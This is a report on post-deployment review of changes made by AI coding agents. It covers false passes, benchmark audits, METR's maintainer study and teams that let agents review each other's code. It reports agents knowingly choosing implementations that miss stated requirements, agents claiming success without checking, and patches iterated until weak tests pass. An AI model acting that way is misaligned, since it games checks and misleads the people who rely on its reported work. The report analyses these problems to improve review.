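# Reviewing AI-generated changes after they ship

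## What a passed check shows about a change

Post-deployment review is the inspection of a change to a working system's code, settings or data after the change goes live. Software teams have long done most of their reviewing before release, with one programmer reading another's work. This is harder with coding agents, which are AI systems that edit a body of code, run tools and submit the result with little step-by-step direction. A few agents can produce more in a day than a team can read, so many teams rely on constraint checks, or guardrails, which automatically test whether a change stays within a limit that somebody set in advance.

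How much a later review can find depends on how often those checks let a wrong change through. In this report, a change is correct if it does what its owners and users needed and causes no unacceptable harm elsewhere, whether or not any check tests for this. A false pass is a wrong change that passes every check the team applied. The studies that have counted false passes most directly used patches (proposed edits to code) on benchmarks, so they covered only code that nobody had merged or deployed.

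### A refund that goes out twice

A hypothetical online shop pays refunds through an outside payment provider. When the provider responds slowly, the shop's software times out and marks the refund as failed, and customers complain. A manager asks a coding agent to make the software retry refunds after a timeout. The agent edits two files, both on its permitted list, and adds some tests, and all the checks pass. Over the following week, most customers receive their refunds, but some are refunded twice.

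When a refund request times out, the shop knows only that no answer arrived in time. The provider may never have received the request, in which case the shop is right to retry. But if the provider paid the refund and the confirmation came late, a retry pays it again. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the shop attaches to every attempt at the same refund so that the provider can recognise a repeat. An article on IET EngX, the online community of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, describes nearly the same fault in which a retry charges a customer twice, although the tidy new code passes all the tests that came with it.

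The problem starts with the manager's request. The manager wanted each customer to receive the right amount once, and retrying was a guess at how to achieve that. Checking the refund's status before sending anything again might have been a better guess. Somebody then turns the manager's request into a written requirement to resend the refund request up to three times if the provider does not answer within ten seconds, which does not rule out paying a customer twice.

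The edited code can violate even a written requirement. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that consider an implementation that meets a stated requirement, then choose one that doesn't, for a reason they find acceptable. Even if the shop had required a single payment, the agent might have considered an idempotency key, noticed that the existing code had no field for one, and settled for a plain retry. In the business workflows of *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), some agents wrote correct code based on a misunderstanding of the business, and some assumed the task had succeeded because the code had.

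The agent submits its edit as a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that goes through checks before it is merged, or accepted, into the main code. Merging doesn't affect customers yet, but it can create new problems. For example, another pull request merged an hour earlier may have added retries to the shop's shared networking code, so that two layers of three attempts each result in nine attempts. The build then turns the main code into the package that the servers run, and it can include a different version of the provider's library from the one the tests used.

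Deployment puts that package into live use, possibly days after the merge and possibly on a few servers first. A wrong setting at this point could cut the ten-second wait to one second and make late confirmations routine instead of rare. Because deployment follows the merge, a count of merged changes can include some that never reached users. If a programmer reverts a change (undoes it with a later one) before release, it may have harmed nobody.

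Users' experience depends on things outside the shop's code, such as how often the provider responds late and whether it recognises repeated requests. Meanwhile, the shop's dashboard probably looks better than before because fewer refunds are marked as failed.

### What each check establishes

Every check on the refund change returned a true result. Each result was about something narrower than whether the change was correct.

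| Constraint check | What a pass establishes | The refund change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission and file limits | The agent edited only the files, and used only the tools, that its permissions cover | Both files were on the list; paying twice requires no forbidden file |
| Linters, which search code for bad style and common slips | The code matches none of the patterns in the linter's rules | A duplicate payment is not a pattern in the text |
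| Type checks | The checker found no place where a value of one kind stands where the code needs another | The amount is a valid sum of money both times |
| Tests | On the inputs somebody chose, in the test environment, the program gave the results that the assertions require | After a simulated timeout the refund ended as "complete" |
| Security scanners | The code and the libraries it uses match no weakness in the scanner's rules or lists | No attacker is involved |
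| Limits on live measurements | For the traffic and period observed, the chosen numbers stayed within their thresholds | Failed refunds fell; nobody measured refunds per order |

MathWorks' *Code Prover Analysis Following Red and Orange Checks* describes a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. The analyser marks a possible run-time error in orange, then continues with only the execution paths that avoided the error. A green mark further down therefore means that the operation causes no run-time error on the remaining paths. It gives no information about the other paths or about whether the operation was the one the business wanted.

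Limits on live measurements are the only check in the table that runs after deployment, under real conditions. Their usefulness depends on what someone chose to measure. A limit on total money refunded per order would have caught the fault within hours, but the limit in place was on failed refunds, which the fault reduced.

The record of a pass can also be wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies and audits of how researchers judge patches. One of them concerned SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. Repairing the program that reads the test logs changed the verdict on 64 patches in one subset and 79 in another, overlapping subset, before anyone added tests.

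### Where false passes come from

The simplest reason a change can pass its checks and still be wrong is that nobody wrote down the requirement it breaks. Everyone at the shop thought "Pay each refund once" was too obvious to write down, so no check enforced it. Unwritten requirements also make a change harder to judge later. Wu and colleagues describe an audit of 877 SWE-bench patches that had passed their tests. Automatically generated tests found 260 patches whose behaviour differed suspiciously from that of the developers' own fixes. People then examined 77 of the 260 by hand, judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. A test can reveal a real difference in behaviour even when the issue description doesn't specify which behaviour was wanted.

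A test can also be too weak to detect a fault. Dodds, in *make your test fail*, gives the example of a function that accepts or rejects passwords. The tests confirm that it rejects passwords that lack a digit or a capital letter. But all of those passwords are also too short, so a programmer can delete the digit rule and every test still passes. A similar problem occurred on SWE-bench with a bug in seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, which mishandled missing values when fitting a curve. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes how a weak test for missing data let an incorrect patch count as correct.

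*SWE-ABS* (2026), a project to strengthen benchmark tests, separates coverage gaps, where no test runs the affected code, from semantic blind spots, where tests run the code but accept behaviour that only looks right. The refund test had a semantic blind spot because it ran the retry line and checked the refund's final status but didn't count payments. A better test, similar to one the IET EngX article proposes, would simulate a provider that pays but responds late, and would require exactly one payment.

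The agent most likely didn't write that test because it believed that a timeout means the provider did nothing, and built a simulated provider that behaves that way. The code and tests then agree because they share the same mistake. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They collected faulty programs that five language models had written for small programming tasks, then had the same models write tests, either after the faulty code in the same conversation or from the task description alone in a fresh one. Tests written after the code caught about 14% of the faults, and tests written from the description caught about 25%. The researchers had picked faults that were hard to detect, so these rates probably don't transfer to ordinary work, but tests written from the description did better for all five models.

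A team monitoring line coverage would not have noticed this problem, because in both conditions the tests ran more than 95% of the lines of code for every model. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) likewise found only a weak correlation between coverage and bug detection when models wrote tests from buggy code. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only about 3% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code exposed the bug.

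Revising code until it passes the tests can increase the share of passing patches that are wrong. Wu and colleagues report an experiment in which two older models produced patches and checked them against generated tests. Of the patches that passed, 50 of 229 (21.8%) from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 (33.0%) from GPT-4o failed a withheld evaluation. After further rounds of revision against the same tests, more patches passed, but a larger share of them failed the withheld evaluation, with 64 of 251 (25.5%) failing for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 71 of 198 (35.9%) for GPT-4o.

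Finally, live conditions differ from test conditions. The shop's simulated provider answered immediately or not at all, whereas the real one sometimes takes eleven seconds. A data migration can succeed on a small sample and lose records on the full database. Benchmarks can't measure how often this difference causes problems, because their patches never leave the test environment, so the frequency can only be guessed until somebody studies deployed changes. The refund change had all four problems, which makes it a convenient example but perhaps an unfair one, because the test for late answers would have stopped it on its own.

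### Plausible patches and correct ones

Researchers ran into false passes well before coding agents existed. Early systems for automatic program repair, in which software fixes bugs in other software, mostly generated many candidate patches and kept whichever passed the tests. According to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020), researchers in the field reported how many patches passed and seldom measured how many were correct until empirical studies forced them to.

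*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the published patches of three systems. It classed a patch as plausible if the patch produced correct outputs for all the inputs in the test suite, and as correct only if it repaired the defect. GenProg, the best known of the three, was reported to have repaired 55 of 105 defects, but Qi and colleagues found correct patches for only 2. Of GenProg's 414 patches, 110 were plausible and 5 were correct. RSRepair had correct patches for 2 of its 24 reported repairs, and AE had them for 3 of its 54.

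Flaws in the testing allowed 304 patches that were not even plausible to pass. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without an error code and did not check the image. For the PHP programming language, the test system used the patched version of PHP to run the script that judged the patch, so a sufficiently broken patch could crash that script and pass.

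Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. For example, libtiff had a faulty check against integer overflow, and the patches removed the check, which reopened a vulnerability that could let an attacker run code. Qi and colleagues repaired the test machinery, added tests that exposed each wrong patch and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong, and after they added tests for those too, it produced none. They also built a system called Kali that can only remove functionality, and it did at least as well as the three systems they were evaluating.

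Those ratios come from systems that searched more or less blindly through edits. Current agents read the issue and the surrounding code, so we shouldn't expect 2 in 55 from them, but their changes can still pass the tests and be wrong. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 4,487 attempts by recent frontier models that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. For each attempt, an AI agent looked for a requirement in the task description that the code might break and wrote a test for it. The test counted only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it, the attempt failed it, and another AI agent agreed that the task required the behaviour. By this measure, 1,545 of the passing attempts (34.4%) were wrong.

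The share varied widely between benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a subset that professional developers had screened, it was 7.6%. It was 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose designers wrote its tests from scratch to avoid weak ones, and 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, though only 28 attempts passed there. The judging was fully automatic, so some of the 1,545 verdicts may be wrong, but each comes with a test that anyone can rerun.

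### How much a pass is worth

Three quantities determine how far to trust a pass. Let p be the share of changes that are correct before any checking, s the share of correct changes that pass, and f the share of wrong changes that pass. Then

P(correct | pass) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The fraction divides the correct changes that pass by all changes that pass. As an invented example, suppose p = 0.70, s = 0.95 and f = 0.30. Out of 1,000 submitted changes, 700 are correct and 665 of those pass, while 300 are wrong and 90 of those pass. Of the 755 changes that pass, about 88% are correct and 12% are wrong.

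With p and s fixed, the answer moves with f like this:

| f (share of wrong changes that pass) | Passing changes that are correct | Wrong changes per 1,000 that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 97.8% | 22 |
| 0.10 | 95.7% | 43 |
| 0.30 | 88.1% | 119 |
| 0.50 | 81.6% | 184 |
| 1.00 | 68.9% | 311 |

The calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. A pass multiplies the odds that a change is correct by s/f. Here the odds start at 7 to 3 and the multiplier is about 3.2, which gives odds of roughly 7.4 to 1. If a check passes wrong changes as often as correct ones, the multiplier is 1 and a pass gives no evidence that the change is correct, however high the pass rate.

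The share of wrong changes that pass a check, f, is an average over very different faults. A type checker may catch nearly every fault of one kind but miss every double refund, and adding a stricter linter won't help catch those. The values of f for two checks can be multiplied only if the checks' failures are unrelated. In that case, if each check lets through 30% of wrong changes, only 9% get past both. If both checks rest on the agent's belief about timeouts, the figure stays near 30%.

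Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, ran tests written by agents against 82,579 patches for 619 tasks. Tests by GPT-5.6-sol accepted 50.2% of the correct patches and rejected 88.6% of the wrong ones, so s is about 0.50 and f is at most 0.11. Tests by Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 76.5% and rejected 74.1%, so s is about 0.76 and f is at most 0.26. The f values are upper bounds because some runs gave no usable verdict. If 700 of 1,000 submissions were correct, the GPT-5.6-sol tests would pass about 351 correct changes and at most 34 wrong ones, and the Claude tests would pass about 535 and at most 78. A smaller share of the changes that passed the GPT-5.6-sol tests would be wrong, but about half of the correct changes would not pass.

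I would not rely too heavily on these values, because "correct" in the study means passing the benchmark's official tests, and Lu and colleagues chose hard tasks on purpose. The values still suggest that the invented s of 0.95 may be too high for agent-written tests. The same trade-off appears when people deliberately strengthen tests. Wu and colleagues report that in the SWE-ABS project, 53 of 500 tasks at first received new tests tied to details of one solution, and such tests can fail a good alternative.

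The share of passes that are false depends as much on the quality of the attempts as on the checks. Yao and colleagues had 8,862 attempts, of which 4,375 failed the benchmark's tests. If their audit is accurate and every failing attempt was wrong, 1,545 of 5,920 wrong attempts passed, which gives an f of about 0.26. That is slightly better than the 0.30 in the invented example. Yet about a third of the passes were false, against 12% in the example, because only about 33% of the attempts were correct, compared with the example's 70%. A team that keeps the same checks but gives its agent harder work should expect a larger share of its passes to be false.

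Nobody can work out p, s or f from the check results alone. A dashboard shows the overall pass rate, 75.5% in the invented case, and many combinations of the three produce that rate. To separate them, somebody has to inspect changes and decide which were correct. Project maintainers did this for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, with patches that had passed their tests. A team can do the same with a sample of the changes it has shipped.

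## Maintainers examine AI patches that passed their tests

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which pull requests to merge, and they are the people best placed to judge a patch. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, published in March 2026, METR had four maintainers review patches by coding agents much as they would review real submissions. Two maintain scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and the other two maintain Sphinx, which builds documentation, and pytest, a testing tool. METR concluded that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the patches that pass SWE-bench's tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. The reviews took place in private copies of the projects, so nobody merged or deployed any of these patches.

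### The grader and the reviewers

The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from twelve open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that a developer once resolved with a pull request. The agent gets the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a patch without seeing the tests. An automatic grader then runs two sets of tests, and the patch has to pass all of them. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once a patch resolves the issue. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass, which guards against damage elsewhere. OpenAI chose the 500 problems in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three software engineers had checked each candidate for unfair tests and vague descriptions, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

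METR used existing runs by five models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) on 95 issues from the three projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The per-model counts add up to 265 patches that passed the grader, and the other 31 probably failed it and were reviewed as a separate check.

Maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any refusal, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. They were told that some patches came from humans, but not which ones. They may sometimes have guessed, because AI-written code has recognisable patterns and the human patches were already part of the projects.

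Unlike in an ordinary review, the maintainers did not have continuous integration, a service that runs the tests and linters on every pull request, because it could not run on such old versions of the code. They knew that a patch had passed its tests only because METR told them. Without those tools, a reviewer might miss a breakage or reject a sound patch out of caution, so it's hard to say whether this helped or hurt the agents' results. METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents, because it had not set them up to write tests.

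The agents had no chance to revise their patches. In ordinary work, a human contributor who is asked for changes often reads the comments and tries again. The study therefore measures how often a first attempt was good enough, and METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of reaching the standard.

### A second look at human patches

Maintainers disagree with each other about code, and they can disagree with their own earlier decisions. To measure this, METR also submitted 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had once merged. The maintainers accepted 32, or about 68%.

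The refused patches were mostly close to acceptable. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches about 90% of the way to mergeable, and they rated around 85% of them at least 80% of the way there. METR takes this as a sign that the final decision is partly a matter of taste, but standards that have tightened since the original merge could produce the same pattern.

METR then expressed every acceptance rate as a percentage of that 68%. Suppose a model's patches pass the grader on 60% of issues and the maintainers accept patches for 34%, a gap of 26 points. Dividing 34 by 68 gives an adjusted acceptance rate of 50%, which narrows the gap to 10 points. The grader's score stays at 60% because the grader accepted all the human patches, so its score is divided by 100%.

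Across the five real models, acceptance averaged 34.9 points below the grader's score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. Only one pair of averages fits both gaps, so we can work backwards to it:

| Average over the five models (approximate) | Grader | Maintainers | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before adjustment | 58% | 23% | 35 points |
| After adjustment | 58% | 33% | 24 points |

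On these figures, the maintainers refused about 60% of the patches that had passed their tests, or a little over 40% after the adjustment. The unadjusted gap reflects how often these four maintainers would have accepted the patches. The adjustment is meant to remove refusals that a good human patch would also have received.

That adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches about as often as they rejected the human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch. If they accept some bad ones, the adjusted figure is too high. If they recognised some of the human patches and accepted them for that reason, the 68% baseline is too high and the adjusted figure is too low. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, so an acceptance rate of 34% could become anything from 43% to 63% after adjustment, and METR's error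 bars don't include this uncertainty.

Still, a gap of roughly this size appears under a looser standard. When METR counted every patch that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to mergeable, the grader's score was 23.8 points higher than the maintainers', without adjustment. The adjusted gap varied a lot between projects, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the project's effect can't be separated from the reviewer's.

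Maintainers' decisions in working projects are noisy too. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual review of 717 pull requests from coding agents. Of the rejected ones, 33.1% had no identifiable reason for rejection, and only 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent. Acceptance can also mislead. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports speed tests on 30 performance fixes that agents wrote and maintainers merged. Nine brought no significant gain or slowed the program on the main workload. Usable tests came with 28 of the fixes, but for 17 of those, the tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they couldn't have shown the maintainer whether the fix worked.

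### Why the maintainers refused patches

The maintainers in METR's study could give one of three main reasons for refusing a patch: it didn't resolve the issue or contained bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Some refusals had no recorded reason.

A false pass is a patch that passes its tests but leaves the bug in place or breaks something else. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. With Claude 4 Opus, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests passed, and maintainers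 objected only to their quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Anthropic models.

A maintainer may refuse a patch over its quality even if it works correctly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark built by Cognition, which sells a coding agent. The task was to send every warning in a program through one new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the remaining lines straight to the program's error output. Users currently see the same text as they would if every line went through the function. But if somebody later changes where the function sends its output, only the first line will go to the new place. The project's maintainer counts this as a reason to refuse the patch.

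Maintainers can reasonably refuse a patch for that, and it matters to whoever edits the program next, but no user would have noticed anything after deployment. So the share of passing patches that are wrong is probably a good deal smaller than the share that maintainers refuse.

In an earlier and much smaller METR study, *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, and its patches passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff, who were not maintainers of the projects, examined 15 patches, only four of which had passed the tests, and judged none mergeable as it stood. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and two had other quality problems. One did not do its main job properly.

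One in four can't be treated as a rate, because four patches are far too small a sample. But the result suggests that the outcome depends heavily on what reviewers demand, because all four patches shared the fault that METR told maintainers to ignore in 2026. The reviewers estimated that the patches needed an average of 26 minutes of repair each, but called this a very rough judgement. The tasks were also much bigger in the 2025 study, where the human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study.

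### Whether newer models do better

The newest model METR tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from September 2025, and several generations have followed it. The study's trend, which METR calls weak evidence, doesn't clearly show whether the gap has since narrowed. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's score, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference was not significant at the 5% level. When METR included only models that led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than the score.

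METR also converted both rates into time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the grader's results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. The benchmark has few very short or very long tasks, so these estimates rely heavily on extrapolation, and METR draws no firm conclusion about how fast the horizons grow.

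Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* reanalyzes the same acceptance rates. The blog's author fitted three trends to the data and tested each by predicting every model's rate from the others. A flat line had the smallest error (0.0100), followed by a single step (0.0117) and METR's rising line (0.0129). The post concludes that models had not become better programmers for over a year. Five data points are too few to support that conclusion. They mix models of different sizes from two companies, and a flat line often has the smallest error when data are few and noisy. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, one of the METR study's authors, drew nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold shortfall closes quickly.

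Nobody seems to have repeated the study with 2026 models. METR's list of short research updates, *Notes*, includes no follow-up as of mid-November 2026. The closest thing to a repeat is FrontierCode, the benchmark with the warning function. More than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 tasks and, for each, the criteria a patch would have to meet for them to merge it. Automatic graders, some of them language models, apply those criteria. A patch scores zero if it misses any criterion the maintainer considers essential.

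When FrontierCode came out in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. By October, LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6% on the 100 hardest tasks of version 1.1. The versions may not be strictly comparable. For instance, version 1.1 gives zero to runs in which the agent looked up a solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. The rise is still large enough to suggest that newer models meet more of what maintainers ask for. It doesn't show whether the gap in METR's study has closed, because FrontierCode combines tests and quality in a single score.

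### Tests that reject correct work

METR assumed that maintainers would refuse any patch that failed the grader. It checked this with 31 failing patches covering 27 issues and found one issue where the grader had rejected a valid fix. These patches were not a random sample, and one in 27 is consistent with a true rate of nearly a fifth.

OpenAI looked for this error directly in an audit published in February 2026. The audit covered the 138 of 500 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

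In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. One problem from pylint, a Python linter, is to make a diagram tool read type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, so a working solution fails if its author chose another name. In 26 others, the tests covered behaviour that the issue didn't describe. One issue from sympy, an algebra library, describes a single missing root in a calculation, but the original pull request also fixed two other issues, and its tests check all three. The remaining seven problems had various other flaws.

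The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI audited. A good model had kept failing these problems, so they were more likely than the rest to have tests that reject correct work. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit. Even 16.4% is well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%.

When flawed tests require details that the issue doesn't specify, a model can also score higher by having seen the original fix in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description. One, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes.

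In February OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. It withdrew the recommendation in July, after a second audit described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. This audit started with all 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them as possibly broken, based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. In one review of those 286, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken. In another, five engineers judged each task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, and the 445 tasks that the filter passed were not reviewed further.

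Besides tests that reject correct work, that 30% includes descriptions that pointed models towards the wrong behaviour and tests too weak to catch incomplete fixes. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents and researcher did so in 4.1%. So even trained reviewers who had the reference solution disagreed about whether a test was too strict or too weak.

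Datacurve, the company behind the rival benchmark DeepSWE, tried to measure how often SWE-bench Pro's official tests reject correct patches and accept wrong ones, using 30 randomly chosen tasks. According to VentureBeat, an AI judge decided whether each patch solved its problem. The tests had rejected 24% of the correct patches and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. For DeepSWE, Datacurve reported rates of 1.1% and 0.3%. Those rates are very hard to reconcile with the audit by Yao and colleagues, who judged a large share of DeepSWE's passing attempts wrong. However, the two audits covered different attempts and may have used different standards.

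Stronger tests still misjudge some patches. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined 90 agent-written Django patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The strengthened tests from the SWE-ABS project had rejected 60 and accepted 30. AI agents and the three authors rechecked every verdict against written rules, and the first author made the final decisions. Eight of the 60 rejected patches were correct. In most of these cases, the test required a detail that the issue didn't specify, such as a helper's name or the wording of a message. Three of the 30 accepted patches were wrong because each mishandled an input that no test covered. A further check, by an AI model alone, suggested that for 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong after this review, the issue may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks.

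## Two teams that do not require people to review code

A small team at OpenAI merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months without requiring anyone to read them. That is about five times as many as the 296 patches that four maintainers judged for METR. StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to other systems, forbade its AI team to review code. Both teams published their reasons in February 2026, and together they make the strongest case for relying on constraints. Both describe software that people use, so their evidence comes from a later stage than METR's.

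### A million lines at OpenAI

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product that started as an empty repository in late August 2025. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote everything in it, including the tests, the documentation and the team's own tools. Five months later the repository held about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the work at first, and the team later grew to seven. Hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product, and outside testers had an early version.

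Three engineers would each have had to read about 3,000 lines per working day to read all of those lines once, not counting code that later changes replaced. The team made human review optional and moved almost all reviewing to agents. Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, then answers their comments and revises the change until the reviewing agents approve it.

Many of the rules that replace human review govern how the code is structured. The team divides the application into business domains, and each domain into six fixed layers that run from data types to the user interface. Code may depend on other layers in only one direction, and services that every domain needs, such as login, must come in through a single interface. If an agent breaks one of these rules, a custom linter or a structural test (a test of how the code is arranged) rejects the change. The linter's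 error message includes instructions for the agent to fix the problem. Other rules cover the format of logs, the naming of data types and the length of files.

Teams usually put off this much structure until they have hundreds of engineers. Lopopolo wanted it early because Codex copies whatever patterns it finds in the repository, including bad ones.

The agents also check how the application behaves. Codex can start a separate copy of the application for each change, operate it through browser tools, and read its logs and measurements. With access to those measurements, it can work to a requirement set by an engineer, such as starting up in under 800 milliseconds. To fix a bug, Codex can record a video of the failure, write a fix, and record a second video of the application working.

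Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, objects in a response, *Harness Engineering* (2026), that all the measures serve long-term maintainability and none verify functionality and behaviour. That seems a little harsh, given the videos and the measurements, but an agent chooses what to try in the application and decides whether the result looks right. Lopopolo writes that people turn user feedback into acceptance criteria and "validate outcomes", but he doesn't explain how they validate them.

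### The argument from cheap correction

Few checks can block a merge in this repository. When a test fails only some of the time, the team often runs it again later instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive".

In his talk *Harness Engineering* (2026), at the AI Engineer Europe conference, Lopopolo explains that each engineer was producing several large pull requests a day, many of which touched the same code. The longer a pull request waited for a human reviewer, the more likely it was to conflict with another, but corrections take people little time because agents make them.

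As a hypothetical example, suppose a review takes 20 minutes and would find a fault in 5% of pull requests. Reviewing 1,500 pull requests would take 500 hours and find 75 faults. If the team skips review and each fault takes two hours to notice and repair after merging, the team spends 150 hours instead, saving 350. Reviewing saves time only if the average fault would take more than 6 hours and 40 minutes to notice and repair after merging.

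The average can hide a rare but very damaging fault, though. If 74 of the faults take two hours each to deal with and the last one does damage worth 400 hours of work, the total is 548 hours, which wipes out the saving. The argument therefore works best where no single fault can do much harm, or where something else catches the harmful ones before they reach users.

Lopopolo writes that merging with so few gates would be irresponsible where throughput is low. He also warns that Codex's ability to take a feature from a prompt to a merge depends on this repository's structure and tools, and that other teams shouldn't expect it without a similar investment.

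He gave further conditions in a spring 2026 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*. The project had no old code to work around. The product is an application that people install, and it doesn't have to meet the reliability standards of infrastructure. Most importantly, merging a change does not release it. A person decides which version to release, and a person must approve a smoke test (a quick trial of the main functions) before the application reaches users.

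So there is time to correct some faults between merging and release, before they affect anybody. A team that deploys every merge automatically doesn't have that time. In the online shop from the start of this report, an agent could repair the retry code in minutes, but that would not recover the money the shop had already paid out twice.

High throughput also makes a fault harder to correct if it is found late, which the argument leaves out. By June 2026 each engineer was producing 70 pull requests a week, according to Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026). (Tessl gives the earlier rate as 3.5 a week, but OpenAI's own figure was 3.5 a day, so the increase was probably about fourfold.) At 70 a week, a team of seven could merge nearly 500 changes on top of a fault that took a week to notice. Some of those changes would rely on the faulty code, and others might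 copy it. Agents can probably fix much of this, but the correction would still take more work than on the first day.

### What people at OpenAI still inspect

The podcast's full title includes "0% human review", but in the interview Lopopolo tells Latent Space that "most of the human review is post merge". He compares his position to that of a technical lead with 500 engineers, who can't follow every pull request. He reads what he calls a representative sample of the code and uses it to work out where the agents are struggling. He doesn't explain how he picks the sample or how large it is. Reading code chosen informally can reveal problems, but he would need a random sample to estimate how common they are.

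When he looks at an agent's business logic, he wants to see that it uses a shared building block that automatically records what the program does, because those records help when something goes wrong later. He cares little about how the agent has arranged the logic.

Lopopolo told Latent Space that he has often lost track of the state of the code. In his conference talk, he said it took him about three weeks to learn that the team had replaced the tool that agents use to operate the application. The new tool worked, so he had no reason to notice. A replacement with a fault that was hard to spot might have gone unnoticed for just as long.

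The team learns about other problems from the running product. The first dozen users had trouble with its speed, and the on-call engineer studied a recording of what the program had been doing. Codex responds to automatic alerts, and after an outage that triggered no alert, it looks for the gap in the monitoring. Lopopolo gives only anecdotes, but they show that deployed changes sometimes failed and the team examined the failures.

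### StrongDM's two rules

In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) sets out two rules for StrongDM's AI team, that people must not write code and must not review it. McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer, founded the team with two colleagues in July 2025. Their reason was a change they had seen in late 2024: with earlier models, mistakes piled up over a long task until the software failed, but with an updated Claude 3.5, further work began to make the software more correct. If that holds, agents that keep working will eventually produce correct software, and people only have to define what working software should do, which StrongDM summarizes in a company statement as "validation replaces code review".

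Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, reports on a visit to the team in October 2025. The software he saw helped manage users' permissions across several connected services, and he found it remarkable that anyone would build security software from unreviewed code. A fault in such software could leave a former employee with access to confidential files. Correcting the code later would end that access, but the person would still have any files they had already copied.

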